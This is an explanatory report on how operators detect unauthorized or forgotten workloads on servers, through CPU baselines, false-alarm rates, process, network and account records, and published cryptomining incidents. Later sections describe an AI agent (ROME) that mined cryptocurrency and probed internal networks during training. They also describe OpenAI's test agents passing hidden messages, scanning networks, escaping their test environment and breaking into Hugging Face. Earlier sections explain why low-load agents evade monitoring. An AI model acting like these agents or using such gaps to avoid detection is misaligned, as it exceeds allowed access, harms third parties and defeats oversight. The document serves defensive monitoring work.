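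The concealment argument is correct for this kind of alarm, which warns that a server is running out of capacity. A typical company server is far from that point.

Daily peaks make an extra workload somewhat harder to hide. A server that averages 10 percent utilization may reach 70 percent every night during its backup, so a program that adds 15 points all day would set off an 80 percent alarm at that hour, although whoever received the alert might still blame the backup. Many servers in IBM's one-minute readings had daily peaks above 50 percent, which leaves less than 30 points below the alarm.

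Lowering the alarm threshold to 30 percent would leave only 20 percentage points for an extra workload to go unnoticed on a server at 10 percent, but the backup alone would then set off the alarm every night. Because the right threshold differs between servers, some monitoring software calculates one for each.

### Comparing a server with its own past

The software can derive that level from a baseline, a record of the server's normal behavior. A common way to express how unusual a new reading is uses the baseline's average and standard deviation:

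z = (new reading − average) / standard deviation

Suppose an extra program adds ten points to each of two servers, and the operator wants an alarm at three standard deviations above the average:

| | Lightly used server | Busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline average | 8 percent | 55 percent |
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 15 points |
| Reading with the extra program | 18 percent | 65 percent |
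| Distance from the average (*z*) | 5 | 0.67 |
| Level of the alarm | 14 percent | 100 percent |

The lightly used server exceeds its alarm level by a wide margin. The alarm on the busy server can never go off, because no reading can exceed 100 percent. The same ten-point increase would not set off a fixed alarm at 80 percent on either machine.

An extra workload is easier to detect when a server's utilization is steady, which is often but not always the case when utilization is low. A server that runs at 5 percent for 22 hours and at 80 percent for two hours of nightly processing averages about 11 percent, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. A workload that adds ten points is then hard to distinguish from normal variation, because it adds less than half a standard deviation. The operator can compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days so that the nightly job no longer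 counts as variation.

Better comparisons also help on busy servers. The minute-to-minute readings of the busy server above might have a standard deviation of 15 points, while its daily averages have one of only 2. If the program runs all day, it raises the daily average by ten points, or five standard deviations, just as on the lightly used server. Low utilization therefore matters less to a company that has chosen its averaging period well than to one that uses simple baselines.

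Some extra workloads are too small to detect this way. An AI agent that calls a remote model might use about 0.8 percent of a 32-core server on average. Even on the steady server that averages 8 percent, that would raise utilization by only 0.4 standard deviations. Averaging over longer periods would help only if the server's normal work were extremely regular.

A baseline also reveals only changes. If the program was already running when the company installed its monitoring software, the baseline includes its work. If the software keeps updating the baseline, it soon includes new work too. Suppose the baseline uses the daily averages of the last 30 days, with a mean of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points before the program adds 10 points. On the program's first day, *z* is 5. By the third day, the two previous high readings have raised the mean and standard deviation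 enough to lower *z* to 2.9. An alarm set at three standard deviations would therefore sound for two days and then stop, although the program was still running. Operators can guard against this by keeping an older baseline for comparison and leaving each alarm open until someone has explained it.

### One server in the average of a fleet

A company that tracks only the average utilization of all its servers has almost no chance of noticing one extra program. If one server out of 1,000 goes from 10 to 60 percent, the average rises by 50 / 1,000, or 0.05 points. Twenty servers would have to rise that much to move the average by one point. Ordinary variation is much larger than 0.05 points. In IBM's two-year record, load was 8 percent higher during working hours than at other times, which is about 0.8 points for a fleet that averages 10 percent.

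One server's extra load barely changes the average of a large fleet, whether the fleet's utilization is low or high. In a busy fleet of 1,000, a server that goes from 40 to 90 percent moves the average by 0.05 points. The ISO measure of utilization has the same limitation, so a company could follow that standard perfectly for years without noticing that one server had become six times as busy.

The remedy is to keep each server's readings. O'Reilly's *Practical Alerting from Time-Series Data*, another chapter by Google's engineers, makes this point about response times. Google looks at their distribution across all the web servers in a region as well as their average. The operator could likewise sort the 1,000 servers by how much their utilization changed since last week, and a server that rose by 50 points would be at or near the top. Five-minute readings from 1,000 servers come to only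 288,000 numbers a day, so storage is not an obstacle.

### False alarms

Someone has to look into the alarms that result, and most of them will have ordinary causes. The share of alarms that are real depends on how common the problem is:

share real = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the share of servers with an unattended workload, *s* (the test's sensitivity) is the share of those servers that set off the alarm, and *f* (the false-alarm rate) is the share of normal servers that set it off.

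Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, one of which runs an unattended workload. The company tests for such workloads with 90 percent sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. On average, each round of testing produces 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 0.9 percent of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, daily testing would require 25 hours of staff time per day. Most people expect a test with these error rates to be right far more often because they overlook how rare the problem is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

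| False-alarm rate | False alarms per round | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 0.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 10 | 8 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1 | 47 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

Raising the sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the test caught every case, only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 percent.

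In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits how well such software can work. In the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he warned that the necessary false-alarm rate may sometimes be too low to achieve.

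Erbacher (2022), of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem remained two decades later. He limits the claim to anomaly detection and similar methods, which don't rely on the known signatures of particular attacks. He writes that the data-mining techniques popular around 2000 all failed because they could not get their false-alarm rates below 10⁻³, or one in a thousand (the paper prints 10³, presumably a misprint). At that rate, about 8 percent of the alarms in the example would be real.

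Axelsson and Erbacher wrote about detecting break-ins, which relies on different data, and utilization readings could produce more or fewer false alarms. The 90 percent and 1 percent in the example are assumptions. A company could estimate its own rates by running a harmless test program on a sample of servers, with their owners' agreement, and counting the alarms that follow.

Servers with very low utilization may produce disproportionately many false alarms. If a server averages 1 percent utilization with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a virus scanner update that adds one point is a change of five standard deviations. The operator can also require a minimum change, such as five points, but the test will then miss workloads that add less than that.

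Waiting for a second alarm can also help, because an unattended workload usually keeps running. If false alarms were independent from one day to the next, requiring an alarm on two days in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.01 percent and the sensitivity from 90 to 81 percent. About 45 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the improvement is smaller because many false alarms recur, as when a software update makes a server busier and it is just as busy the next day.

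A test with the same error rates would produce a much larger share of real alarms if it looked for something common. If 30 percent of the 10,000 servers were comatose, such a test would correctly identify 2,700 of them and wrongly flag 70 others, so about 97 percent of its alarms would be real. A company that has never looked for comatose servers may therefore find unattended programs with less effort by checking what runs on those machines than by watching the whole fleet for unusual readings.

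### How many organizations record utilization?

All of these comparisons require readings. In 2014 NRDC complained that the industry lacked consistent metrics, and recent surveys suggest that most operators still don't collect utilization data for their sustainability records. The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41 percent did in 2024 and 37 percent in 2025. With about 650 answers each year, the four-point drop could be due to chance.

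The share that records utilization was again 37 percent in 2026, according to *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). Only 22 percent of colocation companies record it, because they would have to ask their customers for the readings. Without these companies, the share rises to about 42 percent. It was also higher in North America (44 percent) than in Europe (35.5 percent).

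These numbers probably understate how many companies have the readings. The survey asked which metrics an organization collects "for corporate sustainability purposes," and Donnellan and colleagues write that IT teams do monitor and manage utilization. An administrator may have CPU graphs that never reach the person who fills in the sustainability report. But a company that collects utilization for such a report might need only a yearly average for the fleet, which would not reveal one extra program.

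By comparison, 87 percent of the operators in the 2026 survey track power consumption. Many of them therefore know more about their power use than about their processor use, but one extra workload barely changes the reading of a meter that many servers share.

*Data Center Optimization*, a 2017 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives an older but more official count. It covers 22 federal agencies that together owned 4,528 data centers. As of February 2017, they reported automated monitoring tools at 123 of them, or about 3 percent. Four agencies, including NASA, had the tools at all their data centers, and eight reported none. The eight included the Department of Defense, which owned 2,578 of the data centers. Without it, the share is about 6 percent. Some of the eight were still finding out what they had.

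The audit also explains why the tools were missing. Treasury officials told GAO that their servers could measure how busy they were, but that most of the department's data centers could not combine the readings centrally. Each server's administrator could have looked up the local reading, but nobody could have sorted all the servers by how much their readings had changed. The Department of Veterans Affairs had trouble deciding what should count as busy and whether to measure in seconds, minutes or hours. Eight agencies complained about the initial cost of monitoring tools.

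Later figures are harder to interpret because the government changed what agencies had to report. In June 2019 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told each agency to write its own definition of an underutilized server and count the servers that met it. Agencies no longer had to report actual utilization, and their definitions varied widely, according to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2021). GAO later reported that 14 of 24 agencies met the utilization target in September 2022. However, an agency with a lenient definition could meet the target with nearly idle servers. GAO had asked OMB to revise the measure, and OMB was still working on it in August 2024.

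### Evidence that does not depend on load

A company can also look for the program itself instead of its effect on utilization. The operating system keeps a list of running processes, with the account each one runs under and the time it started. An extra program appears on this list whether the server's utilization is 5 or 95 percent.

It is hard to know which entries belong there. In a fleet with many similar servers, the operator can count how many machines run each program and start with the programs that appear on only one. This works less well in a company with hundreds of single-application servers, where unique programs are normal. On a virtualization host, the operator has to collect the list inside each virtual machine, because the virtualization software by itself shows only that a virtual machine is running. In a fleet like IBM's, that would mean about eleven lists per host.

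A software inventory, which records the programs a company has approved and where they should run, makes the process list much easier to interpret. The inventory has to be current, and updating it by hand is slow. In 2016 OMB told federal agencies to replace manual inventories of their systems, software and hardware with automated tools. An inventory can also leave out whole facilities. After OMB narrowed its definition of a data center in 2019, agencies dropped about 4,500 facilities from their lists. GAO objected that each one was a possible access point for attackers and that the government would lose track of the risk.

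Network records are especially useful for detecting an AI agent that calls a remote model, because the agent has to contact the model's provider at every step, however little of the processor it uses. A payroll server normally communicates with a few known systems, so regular traffic to an AI company would stand out. The enterprise needs a list of the servers that are allowed to use such services. A model that runs on the server itself may make no outside connections, but it uses a lot of memory.

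Account activity shows who started a program and under whose authority it runs. If an account belongs to someone who left the company in March, a program started from it in June needs an explanation.

| Evidence | Effect of low utilization | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CPU alarm at a fixed level | Hides the workload | Leaves a lot of room on idle servers |
| CPU baseline for each server | Usually exposes the workload | False alarms, and work that predates the baseline |
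| Fleet average | None | Hides any single server |
| Process list | None | Needs a record of what should be running |
| Software inventory | None | Often out of date or incomplete |
| Network connections | None | A local program may not have any |
| Account activity | None | A valid account looks normal |

An additional program or connection is easier to notice on a server that has few of them, whatever its load. Servers with little to do often have fewer, but a host that runs eleven virtual machines at 10 percent utilization has far more to check than a server that spends all day on one simulation.

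These methods work best against programs that nobody approved. An unattended workload may have been approved years ago. If so, it is in the inventory, contacts only permitted systems and runs under a valid account, but nobody is responsible for it. To find such a workload, the company has to record an owner for each program and compare the owners with its list of current staff.

This check is unlikely to have the false-alarm problem, because programs often lose their owners. If a company has 3,000 programs with one named owner each, and 10 percent of its staff leave every year, about 300 programs a year will need a new owner. Some will already have a new owner whom nobody recorded. The rest are unattended, and the check doesn't depend on their utilization.

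### How long would the workload stay?

Even if nobody notices an unattended workload, its server will eventually be replaced. Operators in the 2026 survey replace their servers after about 41 months, so a program that starts at a random point in a server's life would have about 20 months on average before replacement.

Many programs outlast that limit. In the European data from 2018, 40 percent of servers were more than five years old, and a forgotten server is less likely than most to be scheduled for replacement. A virtual machine can also move to a new host with a forgotten program still inside it.

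How long the workload stays depends more on how often someone checks. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, the probability that the program is still running after *m* months is (1 − *q*)ᵐ, where *q* is the monthly chance:

| Monthly chance of discovery | Still running after 12 months | Still running after 41 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 89 percent | 66 percent |
| 5 percent | 54 percent | 12 percent |
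| 10 percent | 28 percent | 1 percent |

Without slowdowns, there is one less reason to look at a server, so the monthly chance of finding an extra program is lower, but not zero. If other checks had a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, most such programs would be found within a year. At 1 percent, most would still be there when the company replaced the server.

The formula overstates the benefit of repeating the same kind of check. A program that uses too little CPU to stand out from this month's baseline will also be missed next month, so repeating the check does not make discovery more likely. A company that already monitors CPU readings would gain more from asking every program's owner once a year whether the program is still needed than from adding more CPU checks.

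## How have unauthorized workloads on other people's servers been found?

In the best-documented cases, the first sign of an unauthorized program was usually its network traffic, a warning from a cloud provider, or a report from an outsider. Processor load was rarely the first sign, even for programs that can use every available core. In one exception, AI agents at OpenAI overloaded an internal service in July 2026.

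Most public cases involve cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer performs long calculations in return for newly created coins. Mining on someone else's machines can be profitable because the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. According to the *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) from the US National Science Foundation's inspector general, a researcher used over $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The bitcoins were worth less than 7% of the computing time, so he would have lost money if he had paid for it himself.

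Mining should be easy to detect by monitoring load. A miner that takes every free core raises a server from 10 percent utilization to nearly 100, which would set off an alarm set at 80 percent. The technology site Motherboard called a hard-working CPU one of the signs of mining. If load monitoring seldom exposes miners, it is even less likely to expose a forgotten program that uses 1 percent of a server.

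### Two cases where load would have revealed little

In 2018 the security company RedLock reported that someone had been mining cryptocurrency in a cloud account belonging to the carmaker Tesla. RedLock found the mining while searching for management consoles that companies had left open to the internet, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers infiltrated Tesla's Amazon cloud account to mine cryptocurrency*. It had found hundreds of these open consoles over time, and it told Tesla immediately, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Tesla Falls to Crypto-Jackers* reports. RedLock saw that CPU usage on the servers "was not very high," according to TechTarget, and believed this was deliberate.

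Tesla's case fits the concealment argument best of the mining cases, because the load was moderate and an outsider found the program. But nobody reported how busy the servers had been before the mining. Usage that was "not very high" could mean 15 percent on servers that normally ran at 5, which comparison with a baseline would have revealed, or 40 percent on servers that normally ran at 35. Trend Micro's *Tesla and Jenkins Servers Fall Victim to Cryptominers* had no information on how long the mining had lasted. If it had lasted only a few days, Tesla might still have found it without help. RedLock sold cloud security, so it had a reason to stress that companies miss such programs.

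On the university supercomputers, load would probably have revealed little for a different reason. Such machines often have a queue of waiting jobs, so an extra job may lengthen the queue without raising utilization much. NSF OIG says it received reports of the misuse but doesn't explain how it was discovered. Judging by the $150,000 figure, someone could work out how much computer time the researcher had used. A company that doesn't record server use by person or department couldn't calculate this.

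### Network traffic and account activity

In April 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) searched federal agencies' past network traffic for signs of break-ins. It found that one agency's network had exchanged data with an address known for attacks on a particular kind of server. CISA informed the agency, then investigated on site from mid-June to mid-July. CISA and FBI's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) reports that this investigation found cryptocurrency-mining software that intruders had installed on a server. They had been in the network since at least February.

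CISA and the FBI do not report how busy the server was or whether anyone had noticed a slowdown. The traffic that led CISA to the agency was connected with the break-in, not the mining. If an employee had installed the same mining software and forgotten about it, this search would not have found it.

Amazon's security engineers discovered a larger mining campaign, which began on November 2, 2025, by noticing similar activity in several customers' accounts, a comparison no single customer could have made. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* lists the signals its monitoring product picked up, including connections to known mining addresses, logins from an unusual network and location, and requests that the accounts did not normally make. An optional feature can also recognize mining programs running on a machine. AWS sells this product, so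 its praise for the detection is partly advertising.

The intruders had set the mining program to use all processor cores, but they ran it on new machines they had created in the customers' accounts, so there was no earlier utilization to compare with. Near-100-percent utilization on a new rented machine is not suspicious in itself, because customers often rent machines for heavy work. AWS advises customers to watch for unusual requests for processor capacity, but this would show how much capacity someone has reserved, not how much a program uses.

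An intruder in a company's own data center can't create more physical servers, so a miner has to run on existing ones. A sudden rise in load would stand out if the company kept a baseline for each server. Load could therefore be more useful for detecting miners there than it was in Amazon's case.

### Why cost is a better signal in the cloud

In the fall of 2024, Microsoft notified the US Agency for International Development (USAID) that intruders had broken into its cloud account. FedScoop reports in *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*, based on agency documents, that the intruders used the account to mine cryptocurrency and ran up about $500,000 in charges. USAID had not continuously monitored the cloud system's security alerts and began doing so afterwards. FedScoop doesn't explain what Microsoft had noticed, or whether anyone at USAID had questioned the rising charges.

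Microsoft has also observed mining attacks that cost the targeted organizations more than $300,000 in computing fees. Cloud customers can set spending alerts, which don't require utilization readings, but an alert helps only if someone reads it while the bill is still small.

Mining on a company's own server adds far less to its bills, because the company has already paid for the hardware. Suppose a server draws 200 watts when idle and 400 watts at full utilization. A miner that raises its utilization from 10 to 100 percent raises its power draw from 220 to 400 watts. Over a year, including cooling and other overhead, the extra 180 watts come to about 2,290 kilowatt-hours, or $160 to $340 at the electricity prices used earlier. Adding $500,000 to the electricity bill would take roughly 1,500 to 3,100 such servers mining for a whole year.

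### An AI agent that mined during training

One case involves cryptocurrency mining that no person had set up. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces *ROME*, an AI model built to work as an agent and trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. The paper reports that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of forbidden network traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like mining, and some looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network.

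The developers first suspected a faulty network setting or a break-in, but the alerts came back at irregular times over several training runs. When they compared the alert times with their own logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs also showed that the agent had started these actions itself, although no task required them. The firewall identified the servers, but the developers needed a record of the agent's actions to find the cause.

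The developers also observed that the agent had used some of their graphics processors (GPUs) for mining. They write that the first signal did not come from their training curves, the graphs that show how well training is going. Utilization might not have revealed the mining either, because servers used for training are supposed to be busy. Berkeley Lab assumes that they run at 80 percent. A GPU that switches from training to mining can stay just as busy while doing less useful work. *Let It Flow* gives no utilization figures, so it is unclear how much capacity the mining used.

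This case also shows an advantage of network rules for detecting intermittent workloads. A firewall can raise an alert after one forbidden connection, while a program that runs for two minutes on every core of an otherwise idle server raises the hourly CPU average by only about 3 percentage points.

### OpenAI's agents and the overloaded service

The most detailed incident report on AI agents is one OpenAI published in August 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had approved the tests, so the agents' programs were supposed to be running, but what the agents did with their access was unauthorized.

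OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant only to supply them with software packages. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging these messages, as well as instances of unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged an agent that was scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message exchange, but on-call employees advised that there was no need to stop the test.

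Late on July 4, the agents' heavy activity made the package service unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on July 5, and this time the investigators found an unauthorized user account and other unapproved changes. OpenAI took the service offline that day. The outage is the clearest example in these cases of load leading to a discovery, and it supports the idea that people look harder when something stops working. However, OpenAI does not report the machines' CPU utilization, so they may have run out of a resource other than processor capacity.

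The earlier alert had led staff to the right test, so a lack of signals was not the main problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the next day agents found another way to exchange messages.

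The break-in at Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, which included a weekend. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Its monitoring system uses language models to sort security records, and a combination of signals revealed the agents. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches an employee within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened.

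OpenAI, which was running the agents, took longer. It detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI realized only then that the two incidents were the same, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk by the company.

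### What the public record leaves out

None of these accounts reports how busy the machines were before the unauthorized work began:

| Case | Unauthorized activity | Reported load | Known route to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| University supercomputers, reported 2014 | Bitcoin mining | Not given | Reports to the inspector general, original signal unknown |
| Tesla, 2018 | Mining in a cloud account | CPU usage "not very high" | Outside researchers |
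| US federal agency, 2022 | Mining software on a server | Not given | Network traffic linked to a break-in |
| USAID, 2024 | Mining in a cloud account | Not given | Notice from Microsoft |
| Amazon customers, 2025 | Mining on new rented machines | Set to use all cores | Similar activity across accounts, network and account signals |
| ROME, 2025 | Mining by an AI agent in training | Not given | Firewall alerts |
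| OpenAI, July 4–5, 2026 | Misuse of an internal service by AI agents | Enough to cause an outage | Outage and monitoring alert |

The cases therefore can't show whether an extra program is harder to find on a lightly used server than on a busy one. A company could test this by placing the same harmless program on servers with different levels of utilization and recording how long its staff took to find each copy.

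Records include only the unauthorized programs that were found, which can make a detection method look better than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 unauthorized programs, of which 100 contact a known mining address. Network monitoring finds 90 of those 100, and other checks find 9 of the remaining 900. Network monitoring would then account for 91 percent of discoveries, although 901 programs would still be running.

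Many easy discoveries are probably missing from the published cases too. If an administrator sees a server at 100 percent, finds a miner and deletes it the same afternoon, the company has little reason to publish a report. Administrators may therefore find more miners through high load than the published cases suggest. Security companies and cloud providers also write many of the reports, and they tend to describe the signals their own products collect.

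Even well-known incidents can be poorly documented. In May 2020, several European research centers shut down supercomputers after break-ins. EGI (2020), a federation of research computing centers, said mining software had affected some of the targeted facilities. According to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*, none of the affected centers had published details at the time. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) notes that the University of Edinburgh, which had taken its ARCHER supercomputer offline, denied press reports that its own incident involved mining. Counting every center that shut down as a mining case would therefore overstate the total.

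Institutions sometimes learn of a problem from one another before they see any sign of it on their own machines. Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* describes how the supercomputer manager at the University of Bath forwarded an e-mail about problems with the ARCHER supercomputer. Institutions rarely warn each other about a forgotten program, because it concerns only the company that owns the server.

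Independent checks of these accounts are rare and limited. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped investigate the OpenAI incident, but almost all the data it analyzed came from July 7 to 13. Its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration related to the Hugging Face attack. Redwood therefore did not check OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June or of the outage on July 4.

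Mining is also easier to find than most forgotten programs because it usually runs without a break and often contacts addresses unrelated to a company's normal business. The intruder may also leave traces of the break-in. A forgotten program that runs for ten minutes a night under a valid account may show none of these signs. Even an AI agent's regular connections to a remote model may not stand out, because many companies now use the same AI providers for approved work.
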